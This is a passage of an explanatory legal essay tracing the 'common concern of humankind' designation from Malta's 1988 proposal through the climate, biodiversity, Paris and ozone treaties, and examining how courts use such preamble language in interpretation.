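# The legal effect of declaring something a common concern of humankind

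## What the phrase means and where it came from

"Common concern of humankind" is a designation that states give to a problem when they accept that it is the legitimate business of all of them, wherever it arises. The phrase appears in the preambles of the 1992 UN conventions on climate change and on biological diversity, which nearly every state has joined. Older texts use "mankind" and some writers prefer "humanity", but the meaning is the same. Lawyers have disagreed since 1988 about the designation's legal effect. A government that lets its country's emissions rise may well be neglecting a common concern, but that does not necessarily mean it has broken the law, and much of the disagreement is about how to show that such neglect is a breach. The answer would also apply to any other problem that states chose to designate this way, such as frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI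 systems at a given time).

### The law it depends on

States make most international law themselves, as there is no world parliament, and in principle a state is bound only by what it has consented to. The clearest way to consent is by treaty, a written agreement that binds only the states that join it. Customary international law forms more slowly and less visibly. When states generally act in a certain way because they accept that the law requires it, the practice becomes a rule that binds them without a treaty. Custom requires less explicit consent, since a state may be bound by a rule simply because it did not object while the rule was forming.

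Both methods take time, and a rule can be outdated by the time it takes effect. *Standing to Challenge Human Endeavors That Could Change the Climate* (Kirgis, 1990) gives a then-recent example. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrialised countries to halve their consumption of certain ozone-destroying chemicals by the middle of 1999. By the time it entered into force in January 1989, new findings about the ozone layer had made that target look far too weak, and in May 1989, 81 states declared that they intended to phase the chemicals out completely by 2000. This non-binding declaration is an example of soft law, a loose category that also includes most resolutions of the UN General Assembly. Such texts guide conduct, and sometimes help bring about a treaty or a custom, without creating legal duties of their own.

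A treaty opens with a preamble, in which the parties give their reasons. The numbered articles that follow are the operative provisions, which impose the duties. A breach of a treaty ordinarily means a breach of one of these articles. The phrase "common concern" has so far appeared mostly in preambles, so anyone who claims that it has legal effect must explain how a statement in a preamble can produce one.

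Some of these arguments reach the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court. The Court decides disputes between states, and its judgments bind the states in the case. It also gives advisory opinions, which answer legal questions from UN organs and agencies. These opinions are not binding, but they carry great authority, and a state that ignores one may well be breaking the law the opinion describes.

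The most important advisory opinion for common concern is the International Court of Justice's opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025. A campaign by young people in the Pacific led Vanuatu to seek it, and in 2023 the General Assembly unanimously agreed, in resolution 77/276, to put two questions to the Court. It asked what international law obliges states to do to protect the climate system and the wider environment from greenhouse gases emitted by humans. It also asked what the legal consequences are for states that have caused significant harm to the climate, both towards other states (small islands in particular) and towards peoples and individuals of present and future generations. According to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's briefing note *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025), the Court received 91 written statements,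 more than in any earlier advisory proceeding, and heard 96 states and 11 organisations in December 2024. The judges were unanimous. They addressed states in general and left the responsibility of any particular state to later cases. The General Assembly received the opinion in a 142-page document (United Nations, 2025).

### Malta's proposal of 1988

The phrase "common concern of humankind" had a precursor, also introduced by Malta. In 1967 Malta's ambassador to the UN, Arvid Pardo, proposed that states treat the seabed beyond national jurisdiction as "the common heritage of mankind", an area that no state may own and that is managed for the benefit of all. Taylor recounts in *The Common Heritage of Mankind* that Pardo wanted this for the whole ocean but settled for the seabed because he expected powerful states to refuse anything larger. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea applied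 the idea even more narrowly, to the deep seabed and its minerals, which Pardo called "ugly little rocks". Even this narrower version was one reason the United States stayed out of the convention.

Twenty-one years after Pardo's speech, Malta made a similar proposal for the climate. David Attard, a professor of international law at the University of Malta, called for a global strategy to protect the climate in The Times of London in August 1988, and he persuaded the Maltese prime minister to take the matter to the General Assembly. The government agreed on 22 August. These details come from Borg's *Commemorating the 1988 Maltese Initiative on Global Climate Change* (2009), a speech at the unveiling of a monument to the initiative, so the account is sympathetic. The documents support its main points. In a letter of 9 September, Malta's *Request for the inclusion of an additional item in the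 agenda* (1988), the government asked for a declaration "proclaiming climate as part of the common heritage of mankind". The draft resolution of 26 October, Malta's *Conservation of climate as part of the common heritage of mankind* (1988), still had that wording in its title.

By 18 November, Malta's revised draft, *Protection of global climate for present and future generations of mankind* (1988), no longer called climate a common heritage. It had a new title, and its first paragraph described climate change as "a common concern of mankind". Other wording was softened too. The "severe" consequences in the October draft became "potentially severe", and the recital on greenhouse gases now opened with a reference to "emerging evidence". The agenda item kept its original name, which made the final text slightly inconsistent. In the preamble the Assembly thanks Malta for an item on climate as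 common heritage, but paragraph 1 calls climate change a common concern.

Kirgis thought the delegates made the switch to avoid the politically charged debate over what "common heritage" implied for the seabed and outer space. He wrote "presumably" and cited no document for the motive, but his guess is a good one. In 1988 the Law of the Sea Convention had not yet entered into force, and its seabed regime, with an international authority and a duty to share benefits, was the best-known example of what "common heritage" could lead to.

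Borg gives a different reason. She says Attard himself proposed "common concern" because emissions inside national territory cause climate change, and a term that covers them has to leave that territory with the state that owns it. The University of Malta's *A Legal Doctrine owing its origins to the Department of International Law* goes further and credits him with formulating the whole doctrine. The strongest version of this account is hard to square with Malta's own letter and first draft, which both use "heritage", a term that Cottier, Aerni and colleagues (2014), in *The Principle of Common Concern and Climate Change*, note Malta had insisted on. They also find "of common concern" in a 1949 tuna treaty, where it described the fish that all the parties caught. The two explanations may be compatible. Delegations may have wanted to drop "heritage" for political reasons, and Attard may have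 had a replacement ready that was also legally sounder.

### Resolution 43/53

On 6 December 1988 the UN General Assembly adopted the revised text, with minor changes, as *Protection of global climate for present and future generations of mankind* (1988), usually cited as resolution 43/53. Its first paragraph recognises that "climate change is a common concern of mankind" because climate is "an essential condition which sustains life on earth". The Assembly then determined that "necessary and timely action should be taken" within a global framework. (Borg's speech has "global legal framework", but the resolution omits "legal".) It endorsed the new Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the body that assesses climate science for governments, and asked for a review that would include possible elements of a future climate convention. It urged governments to treat climate change as a priority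 but did not tell them, in any of the resolution's thirteen paragraphs, to reduce emissions.

Kirgis called the resolution "ultrasoft" law. Malta had asked for a declaration, which in UN practice is a more solemn instrument for principles of special importance, but the General Assembly had passed an ordinary resolution. He weighed this against the agreement behind the text. The Assembly's voting record shows that it adopted the resolution without a vote, which doesn't always mean that states support a text. When they don't really agree, they usually state reservations after the adoption. Here only the European Community and Malta spoke afterwards, both warmly in favour. Climate Home News also reports that a dozen other countries backed Malta's call to action in the debate, with some mild disagreement.

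The agreement among all these states was nonetheless modest. Kirgis read paragraph 1 as prescribing no conduct but legitimising every state's interest in the climate. That was an advance on the UN's Stockholm conference of 1972, whose action plan had recommended that a state with plans that put the climate at risk consult "other interested States", which implied that some states had no interest. He conceded that this "still is not saying much". By 1990 hardly anyone doubted that states could regulate by treaty something that by nature crosses every border. He argued that if the phrase added anything, it was on the narrower point of who may complain when a state breaks an existing climate rule.

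The phrase spread quickly. An international declaration at Noordwijk in the Netherlands used it in November 1989, and the Assembly repeated it the next month. In December 1990 a group of legal experts met for three days at the University of Malta to work out what the concept meant. The record of their discussions is the UN Environment Programme's *The Meeting of the Group of Legal Experts* (1991), edited by Attard. Well over half of its 83 pages are annexes containing resolutions, summit declarations and extracts from decisions of the International Court of Justice. According to Grech's *The Common Concern of Humanity*, Manfred Lachs, a judge on the Court, remarked that the idea had not yet "crossed the threshold into the kingdom of law".

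The remark is second-hand, but it fits the situation. States had repeated the phrase for two years with almost no dissent, and a very experienced lawyer judged that the repetition had produced no rule. Days later, on 21 December 1990, the Assembly set up the committee that would negotiate the climate convention, and the negotiators put the phrase in the convention's preamble.

### What the words cover

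Cottier and colleagues define "common" and "concern" separately. A matter is "common" when it reaches beyond a single state, and a "concern" is an unresolved problem that states ought to deal with. Calling something a common concern therefore means agreeing that a shared problem exists. They add that this agreement does not by itself oblige anyone to act on it.

The designation usually applies to a problem or a task rather than to the thing affected. The climate convention applies it to climate change and its adverse effects, and the biodiversity convention applies it to the conservation of living things. A draft resolution before the United Nations in 1989 calls environmental degradation of the high seas and similar spaces a common concern without changing the status of those areas. A 2001 treaty on plant genetic resources is an exception. Its parties described the resources themselves as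 a common concern of all countries, because every country's farming relies on crops that came from somewhere else. However, the treaty's exchange system covers only 64 crops and forages, and the states that have the rest keep control of them.

Declaring something a common concern designates a problem, not a resource such as a forest or a mine, so it does not change who owns the resource. Each state keeps permanent sovereignty over its natural resources, which is the right to use and dispose of the resources in its territory as it decides. Cottier and colleagues place common concern within that rule, arguing that it makes the interest of other states legitimate without challenging the title of the state that holds the resource.

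Under most versions of common heritage, by contrast, no state or person may own the area or its resources, though they may use them under joint management. Taylor admits that the term has no agreed definition, but most versions also require states to share the benefits, with particular attention to developing countries, ban military use, and require each generation to pass the area on substantially unimpaired. Joining such a regime means giving up any possible claim to the area, which a state can accept for distant rocks but is very unlikely to accept for its own coal.

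The term "global commons" describes a location outside every state's territory, but not the rules that apply there. The high seas and the deep seabed beneath them are both global commons, yet their rules differ. On the high seas, the traditional rule is freedom, so every state may fish and sail with few restrictions. The common heritage regime governs the deep seabed.

A rainforest that lies wholly within one state is not part of the global commons. Whether it could be common heritage is disputed, and Taylor reports that views differ widely on whether the ban on owning common heritage rules this out. Developing states refused to have common heritage in the biodiversity convention because they saw it as a threat to their right to use their own biological resources. Under common concern, the trees still belong to the state or its citizens, and no foreign government acquires a share in the timber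 or a right to send in rangers. Other states do gain standing to raise the subject. The host government can tell them that they are wrong about its forest policy, but it can no longer reply that conservation is none of their business. Some scholars go further. Cottier and colleagues cite Harald Hohmann, who sees in concepts such as common heritage and common concern a trusteeship duty on the state that has the resource, and a duty on other states to support it. This is a fairly ambitious interpretation, since neither term refers to a trust or a payment.

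The deep seabed's legal status differs in almost every respect. Article 136 of the Law of the Sea Convention declares the area and its resources the common heritage of mankind, and Article 137 forbids any state or person from claiming them. The International Seabed Authority acts on mankind's behalf and must provide for the equitable sharing of the benefits from mining. Calling the seabed a common concern would, if anything, weaken this status. States seem to agree, since the parties to the 2023 treaty on high seas biodiversity listed common heritage among its principles. Both terms can still apply in the same place, since the minerals can be common heritage while the damage that mining does to marine life is a common concern.

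The atmosphere is the hardest of the three to classify, and it is the one the delegates of 1988 needed a word for. Air moves between the high seas and the airspace of states, which have sovereignty there. The emissions that alter it come largely from power stations, farms and roads on national soil. In February 1989 a meeting of legal and policy experts in Canada described the atmosphere as "a common resource of vital interest to mankind", which comes close to saying that it belongs to everybody. The Assembly had avoided suggesting this two months earlier, and the climate convention avoids it too. Not everyone keeps to this distinction between concern and ownership. Borg explains why "concern" suits emissions from national territory, but says in the same speech that the principle protects a common resource outside the sovereignty of any state.

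Common Home of Humanity, a group that campaigns for legal recognition of a stable climate, regards the choice of 1988 as a mistake. It argues that states addressed only the problem and left the stable climate itself without an owner or legal status, and so confined themselves to limiting damage instead of looking after the climate itself. The argument has some merit, because it is hard to bring a claim for harm to something the law does not recognise as an asset. But the group compares the actual resolution with one that Malta sought and failed to get. It is also unclear how a heritage regime for the climate would have worked without restricting what states may burn within their own borders, the point on which they were least likely to yield.

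### What a legal effect would be

It matters whether declaring something a common concern adds any obligation, because states have little selfish reason to deal with such problems. Cottier, in *The Principle of Common Concern of Humankind*, observes that international law has done best where the advantages are mutual, as in trade, where each country opens its market in exchange for access to others. A state that cuts its emissions, however, bears the cost alone and shares the benefit with everyone, including states that do nothing, so goodwill and bargaining achieve less than usual.

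Cottier mentions that the phrase "common concern of humankind" in the climate convention's preamble could be a mere observation of the obvious, since climate change affects everyone in one way or another. The phrase would then be politically useful but have no legal effect.

The effect might instead be indirect, working through rules that exist on other grounds. Suppose a state licenses a very large coal field. Customary law already requires it to act with due diligence, which means taking reasonable measures to keep activities under its control from causing serious harm beyond its borders. A court deciding how much care was enough might demand more because the parties to the climate convention had called climate change a common concern. It might also let a distant state bring the case, on the ground that the harm concerns everyone. In both situations the state would be breaching its duty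 of due diligence, and the designation would affect how strict that duty is or who can invoke it.

If common concern had a direct effect, it would itself be a source of duties, and the state with the coal field could be in breach of it even after complying with every treaty and every other customary rule. Anyone asserting such a duty would have to define it and show that states accept it as law, through a treaty article or general practice. The 1988 resolution does neither. Even Grech, who regards the Court's 2025 opinion as a breakthrough for the concept, writes that the judges did not declare it a binding rule of custom.

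## What the climate and biodiversity treaties attach to the phrase

The committee that the General Assembly set up in December 1990 produced a climate treaty in under eighteen months, while other negotiators were finishing one on biodiversity. Both treaties use the phrase "common concern of humankind" only in their preambles, as does the Paris Agreement of 2015. The duties in their articles vary a good deal in strength.

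The wording of a duty largely decides how strong it is. "Shall" normally marks a binding duty and "should" a recommendation. Under a duty of result, a state has to reach a stated outcome, such as halving its use of a chemical by a fixed date, and missing the outcome is a breach. Under a duty of conduct, the state has to make a proper effort, so an accuser must show that the effort fell short. Qualifiers such as "as appropriate" weaken both kinds of duty, because the state can argue that a step did not suit its circumstances.

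### The climate convention

States adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) on 9 May 1992. In the first recital, the parties call both "change in the Earth's climate" and "its adverse effects" a "common concern of humankind" (United Nations, 1992). The recital is slightly wider than the rest of the treaty because it covers any change in the Earth's climate, while Article 1 limits "climate change" to change that human activity causes on top of natural variability. This probably makes little difference, since the duties that follow all concern human causes and their effects. Seven recitals later, the parties recall each state's sovereign right to exploit its own resources and its responsibility not to let activities under its control damage the environment elsewhere.

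The objective in Article 2 is to stabilise greenhouse gases in the atmosphere at a level that prevents dangerous human interference with the climate. It sets no figure or date, and because it is an objective of the convention, no single party is obliged to meet it. The principles in Article 3 come closest to putting common concern into an article. Under the first, parties "should protect the climate system" for the sake of people living now and of "future generations of humankind". But the article uses "shall" only in its opening words, which require the parties to be guided by the principles.

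The firmer duties start in Article 4, which requires every party to draw up a national inventory of its emissions, run a programme of measures against climate change, and cooperate in research, technology and preparations for adaptation. These are duties of conduct. A state must have a programme, but Article 4 sets no minimum for what the programme must achieve, and each party may take its own development priorities and circumstances into account. In their wider social and economic policies, parties need only consider the climate "to the extent feasible".

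Industrialised countries accepted more. Each of them "shall adopt" national policies to limit its emissions, but the convention does not specify by how much. Its only emissions target is in the next subparagraph, which requires these countries to report on their policies and projected emissions "with the aim of returning individually or jointly to their 1990 levels". Only the reporting is binding. The target date, the end of the decade, is in a different sentence, where the parties merely recognise that such a return would help. The European Community, Japan and most other countries had wanted a target for carbon dioxide, but the United States had opposed it. An earlier United Nations negotiating draft used "guideline" instead of "aim", but neither word creates a duty to reach the target. A state whose emissions rose throughout the 1990s could therefore miss the target without clearly breaching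 the convention, as long as it had policies and reported on them.

The strictest duties concern reports and money. An industrialised country must send its first report within six months of the convention's entry into force. Most developing countries have three years, which may run from the arrival of funding, and the least developed may report when they choose. The richest parties "shall provide new and additional financial resources" to cover the agreed full costs of developing countries' reports and the agreed extra costs of their climate measures. Under Article 4(7), how far developing countries carry out their commitments will depend on whether developed countries deliver the money and technology.

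### The biodiversity convention and sovereign rights

A conference in Nairobi adopted the Convention on Biological Diversity less than two weeks later, on 22 May 1992. Its third recital affirms that "the conservation of biological diversity is a common concern of humankind" (Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity, 2011). The fourth reaffirms that "States have sovereign rights over their own biological resources", and the fifth that states are responsible for conserving their own biodiversity. The parties thus leave individual states with both the resources and most of the work of conserving them. The verbs "affirms" and "reaffirms" fairly reflect the law in 1992, when sovereign rights over resources were settled and common concern was new.

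The convention's articles repeat the preamble's reference to sovereign rights but not its reference to common concern. Article 3 restates the right of states to exploit their own resources, again with the responsibility not to damage the environment beyond their borders. Article 15 leaves it to national governments to decide who may have access to genetic resources, and a foreign researcher who wants samples of a medicinal plant needs the state's prior informed consent unless that state has decided otherwise. In a dispute over logging, the government that has the forest can cite articles on its rights. A government that objects to the logging can cite only the preamble for its claim that the forest concerns everyone, and must then find an article that the logging breaches.

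There are many such articles, most of them soft. Each party "shall, as far as possible and as appropriate", set up protected areas, restore degraded ecosystems, control alien species that threaten native ones, and require impact assessments for damaging projects. Suppose a state protects 2% of its rainforest and licenses logging in the rest. The duty to establish protected areas sets no minimum, so a complainant would have to prove that more protection was both possible and appropriate, and the state knows best whether it was. The qualifier applies even to the duty to notify other states immediately of imminent or grave danger to their biodiversity.

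A few duties have no such qualifier. Parties must report on the measures they have taken and how well they work. Developed countries must provide new and additional funds, though only for costs that the recipient has agreed with the convention's funding mechanism. As in the climate convention, the firmest commitments are about information and finance, and a state can meet all of them even if its wildlife declines.

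The parties set numerical targets later, outside the treaty text. In 2010 they adopted the twenty Aichi targets, which included protecting 17% of land and 10% of coastal and marine areas by 2020. The world fully met none of the twenty. In December 2022 the parties replaced them with the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, which has 23 targets for 2030 and is best known for aiming to conserve at least 30% of the world's land and sea. The framework is a decision of the parties' conference, which makes it soft law, and the 30% is a global figure that no single state is obliged to meet. Governments are supposed to carry out the framework through their national biodiversity strategies. Article 6 of the convention requires each state to draw up such a strategy, but "in accordance with its particular conditions and capabilities". The 23 targets give much more precise content to the task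 that the parties designated a common concern in 1992, but none of them mentions common concern or changes that designation.

### The Paris Agreement and its pledges

In the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement*, which states adopted on 12 December 2015, the phrase moves from the first recital to the eleventh and has a different function. The parties acknowledge that "climate change is a common concern of humankind" and, in the same sentence, that when they act on climate change they "should" respect, promote and consider their obligations on human rights. A list follows that includes the right to health, the rights of indigenous peoples and gender equality. The recital is therefore about how states should treat people while they deal with climate change, and it doesn't call on them to cut emissions. It also creates no new human rights duties, since it refers to the parties' "respective obligations",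 the ones each state already has.

The main duty in the agreement concerns the nationally determined contribution, a climate pledge that each state writes for itself. Each party "shall prepare, communicate and maintain" successive pledges that it intends to achieve, and must submit a new one every five years. It must also pursue domestic measures "with the aim of achieving the objectives of such contributions". Suppose a state pledges to cut its emissions by 40% by 2030 and manages 15%. Missing the target is not in itself a breach, because the duty is one of conduct. The state would have breached the agreement if it had submitted no pledge or taken no measures to meet it.

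The rules on how ambitious a pledge must be are worded more weakly still. Each new pledge "will" go beyond the last one and reflect the state's "highest possible ambition", and "will" can express either a duty or an expectation. The International Court of Justice read this language fairly strictly in its 2025 opinion. Developed countries "should" continue to take the lead with absolute emission targets for their whole economies. The final draft had "shall" in that sentence, and in the last hours of the conference the United States refused to accept the agreement until the word was changed to "should". The delegations presumably expected the choice of verb to matter, and there is no record of a comparable dispute over the recital on common concern.

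Under the agreement, the parties aim to hold warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to pursue efforts towards 1.5°C. These figures apply to the world as a whole, and no article divides the necessary emission cuts among states. Instead, the parties take stock of their collective progress every five years, beginning in 2023, and the result "shall inform" their next pledges. Developed countries must provide finance, but the agreement sets no amount. All parties must supply emission inventories and the information needed to track their pledges, and experts review what they send. The review system and the compliance committee must be non-punitive.

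The phrase has entered a binding rule in only one place, the reporting system for Article 6 of the Paris Agreement, which lets states trade emission reductions. If Ghana cuts emissions in a project that Switzerland pays for, Switzerland may count the reduction towards its own pledge, provided that Ghana does not count it too. At Glasgow in 2021 the parties adopted detailed guidance for these trades. Each participating state must submit an initial report describing how each cooperative arrangement will reflect the agreement's eleventh recital, which the guidance quotes, including the words on common concern. States must therefore report on what the preamble only recommends, but their duty is only to describe. A state that wrote a cursory paragraph on human rights would have supplied the information, although reviewers could call it incomplete. The duty also has little to do with common concern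 as such, because the state must address the list of rights in the second half of the recital.

Ahmad and Bogdanova (2025), in *Sovereignty Strikes Back*, argue that the designation reaches further than the text suggests. In their view, once states recognise a problem as a common concern, the label also applies to the parts of the problem that delay a solution, such as the slow transfer of low-carbon technology to developing countries. The idea is reasonable, but it would change little on its own. The climate convention already requires the richest parties to take "all practicable steps" to promote, facilitate and finance such transfers, "as appropriate". Calling technology transfer a common concern would not remove the qualifiers "practicable" and "as appropriate". Ahmad and Bogdanova also concede that legal instruments have yet to formally endorse even a duty to cooperate as a consequence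 of the designation, although scholars broadly agree that there should be one.

### The ozone treaties, which lack the phrase

A treaty can impose firm obligations without calling its subject a common concern, as the ozone treaties show. They deal with chemicals such as chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, which damage the layer of the atmosphere that blocks ultraviolet light. In UNEP's *Preamble* to the Vienna Convention of 1985, the parties say they are aware of the potential harm to health and the environment and of the need for international cooperation, but they do not call the ozone layer or its depletion a common concern. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 contains the actual controls, and its preamble does not use the phrase either.

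Both treaties predate Malta's proposal of 1988, but the omission still has some significance because the parties later had a chance to add the phrase. In June 1990, eighteen months after the General Assembly had applied it to climate change, they amended the Montreal Protocol and rewrote three of its recitals. They added references to the developmental needs of developing countries, extra money for them and access to technology, but not to common concern.

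The protocol's duties differ in kind from those in the climate and biodiversity conventions. UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* lists a separate article for each group of chemicals, from 2A for CFCs to 2J for hydrofluorocarbons. Under each article, every party "shall ensure" that its consumption stays below a set percentage of a baseline. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, so a government can calculate it from customs and factory records. This is a duty of result, so a party that exceeds its limit has breached the protocol however hard it tried to comply. The parties soon replaced the original target for CFCs with a full phase-out, by 1996 in developed countries and by 2010 in developing ones, with narrow exemptions for essential uses.

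Parties can tighten the schedules without a new treaty. They may bring forward the deadline for a chemical already on the list, by a two-thirds vote if they can't reach consensus, and the change binds every party, including those that voted against it. This largely solves the problem Kirgis described, in which new scientific findings make a target outdated before it takes effect. States rarely accept such an arrangement, because elsewhere they insist firmly on consent.

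The protocol also restricts trade with states that stay outside it, and UNEP's *Article 4* gives the full rules. From 1 January 1990 parties had to ban imports of the main CFCs and halons (chemicals used in fire extinguishers) from non-parties, and from 1 January 1993 they had to ban exports of these chemicals to non-parties. The bans then extend to goods that contain the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Parties also had to examine whether they could restrict goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, which would have covered many electronic components. They must not provide new subsidies, credits or insurance for exporting equipment that would help a non-party produce the controlled chemicals.

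These rules reduce what a government gains by staying out. Without them, a non-party could keep making CFCs cheaply, attract factories leaving the member states, and sell back to those states. The rules cut it off from its largest export markets and its suppliers. Cottier's point that a state acting on a common problem bears the cost alone and shares the benefit still applies to the ozone layer itself, but the trade rules also impose a cost on a state that does nothing.

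Two further paragraphs of Article 4 make the measures fairer and harder to evade. A non-party is exempt from the bans if a meeting of the parties finds that it fully complies with the controls and it has submitted data to prove it, so the bans are really aimed at a state's conduct. A state also counts as a non-party for any chemical whose controls it has not accepted, so it cannot join for the easy chemicals and trade freely in the difficult ones.

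Article 8 provides for a procedure to deal with parties that fail to comply. A party may report another party, or itself if it expects to miss a deadline despite its best efforts. A committee of ten parties examines the case and makes recommendations to the full meeting of the parties. The meeting can offer technical or financial help, issue a caution, or suspend some of the party's rights under the protocol, including rights to trade in the controlled chemicals and to receive funding. The parties have relied mostly on help and on agreed timetables for returning to compliance. Developed countries contribute to a dedicated fund that pays the agreed extra costs of developing countries. Developing countries also had fourteen more years to phase out CFCs.

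### Comparing the treaties

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave the climate convention its first binding emission limits. Industrialised parties had to keep their average emissions in 2008–2012 within fixed caps, which together came to about 5% below 1990 levels. The protocol's preamble recalls the convention but does not repeat the phrase "common concern of humankind".

| Treaty | Phrase | Main duties | Sanctions | Outcome |
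|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Absent | Fixed phase-out of listed chemicals; duty of result | Trade bans against non-parties; possible loss of rights for members | About 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals phased out; ozone layer recovering |
| Climate convention (1992) | First recital | Programmes, reports and finance; 1990 emission levels as an aim | None | Global emissions well above 1990 levels |
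| Biodiversity convention (1992) | Third recital | Protected areas and other measures, "as far as possible and as appropriate" | None | Biodiversity still declining; none of the twenty targets for 2020 fully met |
| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | Absent, but present in its parent convention | Emission caps for industrialised parties; duty of result | Shortfall deducted from the next period's allowance, with a 30% penalty | Countries that stayed in met their caps, some with purchased credits; global emissions rose |
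| Paris Agreement (2015) | Eleventh recital | Submit pledges and pursue measures to meet them | None; the compliance committee is non-punitive | Pledges so far too weak to hold warming well below 2°C |

The General Assembly called climate change a common concern on 6 December 1988, but quantified limits on emissions did not apply until January 2008, more than nineteen years later. States adopted the Kyoto Protocol, which set those limits, on 11 December 1997, and it entered into force in February 2005. The United States, the largest emitter in 1997, never ratified it. Biodiversity has been a common concern in treaty law since 1992, but no state yet owes a quantified duty of conservation under the convention. The first general set of numerical targets for biodiversity came in 2010 and was not binding.

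The ozone negotiations went much faster, though they have to be measured from a different event because there was no designation. The Vienna Convention opened for signature on 22 March 1985, and states signed the Montreal Protocol two and a half years later, on 16 September 1987. According to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1990), the convention entered into force only on 22 September 1988, so governments agreed on the cuts before the framework for them was law. The equivalent interval for the climate, from the adoption of the convention to that of the Kyoto Protocol, was about five and a half years.

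Calling a problem a common concern is neither necessary nor sufficient for creating a hard obligation. States accepted strict, quantified duties in the Montreal Protocol without using the phrase, and they have applied it to biodiversity for decades without accepting such duties.

The comparison doesn't show that the phrase weakens treaties. There are only a handful of cases, and the differences between the problems matter far more than a recital. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and substitutes were in sight by the late 1980s, whereas fossil fuels supplied most of the energy in nearly every economy. States may well use broad language about humankind when they can't agree on anything firmer, so the phrase and the weak duties may have the same cause. The comparison also doesn't show what would have happened without the designation. The climate convention might have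 had fewer parties or taken longer, and its provisions on reporting and finance might have been weaker.

Hydrofluorocarbons are a somewhat better test. They replaced CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners and do almost no harm to the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. In October 2016, ten months after adopting the Paris Agreement, states meeting in Kigali added these gases to the Montreal Protocol, with fixed schedules that reduce their use by 80–85% over the following decades. The trade bans will apply to them from 2033. Nearly all these governments had designated climate change as a common concern, yet they placed the strict duties in the treaty that lacks the phrase. That treaty already had measurable limits, a fund and a way to deal with states outside it, and the industry could see which chemicals would come next.

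## How courts use the phrase to read other rules

Courts read a treaty's articles together with its preamble, so a recital in the preamble can affect the outcome of a dispute even though no state can breach it. Of the legal effects claimed for "common concern of humankind", this is the most modest and the easiest to defend.

### The preamble as context

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the rules for interpreting treaties, which the International Court of Justice also accepts as customary law. Under Article 31, a court must interpret a treaty in good faith, giving its words their ordinary meaning "in their context and in the light of its object and purpose". The article counts the preamble as part of the context, and lawyers also use the preamble to identify the treaty's purpose. The court must also take account of any later agreement between the parties about the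 treaty's meaning, how they have applied it, and other rules of international law that bind them. It weighs all this together, so a recital in the preamble is only one consideration among several.

In the South West Africa cases of 1966, the Court said that the preamble to the UN Charter supplies the moral and political basis for the articles that follow, but that such considerations are not in themselves rules of law. The preamble matters when judges must choose between two plausible meanings of an article.

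For example, Article 5 of the biodiversity convention requires parties to cooperate over places outside every state's jurisdiction and over "other matters of mutual interest", though only where this is possible and appropriate. Suppose a government licenses logging in a rainforest wholly inside its borders. A distant state asks for talks, and the government replies that the forest is not a matter of mutual interest.

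On a narrow reading, the government is right. A matter is of mutual interest only if it affects both states materially, as a shared river or a migratory bird does. On a wide reading, the conservation of any species-rich forest qualifies. The ordinary meaning of the words allows either, so a court would turn to the context. By joining the convention, both states affirmed in the preamble that conserving biodiversity is a common concern of humankind. That is hard to square with the claim that the loss of a rainforest is of interest only to the state that has it, so the recital favours the wide reading. The government could cite the next recital and Article 3, which protect its sovereign rights, but it would probably still have to talk, because talks would leave those rights intact.

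It would not have to stop logging, because "cooperate" cannot sensibly be read as requiring a ban. The recital would not have helped if Article 5 had been narrower. If the parties had written "shared species" instead of "matters of mutual interest", a court could not have used the recital to extend the article to a beetle that lives in one valley.

Judges have used other recitals in this way to decide real cases. In 1998 the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization had to interpret a rule from 1947 that allows states to restrict trade to conserve "exhaustible natural resources". The question was whether the phrase included sea turtles or only things like minerals. The Appellate Body chose the wider meaning, partly because the preamble to the WTO's 1994 founding agreement mentions sustainable development. The United States, which had banned shrimp from countries that did not require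 turtle-safe nets, still lost the case because it had applied the ban unfairly.

### Grech's three kinds of use

Grech sorts courts' uses of common concern into three groups. A use is implicit if the court's reasoning fits the idea but never names it, rhetorical if the court names it without drawing any legal consequence, and doctrinal if the concept is part of the reasoning that leads to the result. He argues that the International Court of Justice's 2025 opinion on climate change was a "doctrinal breakthrough" because the Court built the concept into the structure of its reasoning.

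One way to tell whether a court needed the concept or only mentioned it is to delete the phrase from the decision and ask whether the result would change. This test is a little strict, because judges often give several reasons when one would be enough, and a reason that was unnecessary in one case may be the main one in the next.

In the implicit cases, courts and a UN committee reached strong conclusions about climate change without relying on the phrase. In Urgenda (2019), the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order that the Netherlands cut its emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. It relied on the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights, and rejected the argument that Dutch emissions were too small to matter. In Neubauer (2021), the German Constitutional Court held that parliament had put young people's future freedoms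 at risk by failing to specify properly how emissions would fall after 2030. In 2022, the UN Human Rights Committee found that Australia had not adequately protected the Torres Strait Islanders from the effects of climate change. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights went further in its 2025 advisory opinion. It recognised a right to a healthy climate and treated the ban on massive, irreversible environmental damage as a peremptory rule, which states cannot set aside by treaty.

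Grech reads all four cases as consistent with common concern and regrets that the judges avoided the term. But this consistency is weak evidence that the idea influenced the judges, because almost any decision that requires a state to protect the climate is consistent with the idea that the climate concerns everyone. The cases do establish that courts can impose demanding climate duties through human rights and constitutional law alone.

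In its advisory opinion of 21 May 2024, which a commission of small island states had requested, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea recalled that climate change is a common concern. It held that greenhouse gas emissions from human activities are pollution of the marine environment under the Law of the Sea Convention, so states must take all necessary measures to prevent, reduce and control them, with a stringent standard of due diligence. Grech himself classes the reference to common concern as rhetorical, and he is right, because the tribunal would have reached the same conclusion without it. The convention defines pollution as the introduction by humans of substances or energy into the sea that does harm or is likely to, and the emissions meet that definition because carbon dioxide is a substance and the heat it traps is energy.

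### The 2025 opinion

The International Court of Justice used the phrase more often. The first 315 paragraphs of the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), which run from the history of the request to the end of the part on customary law, contain seven mentions. Three are quotations, and the other four are in the Court's own words, which each time are "common concern" without "humankind".

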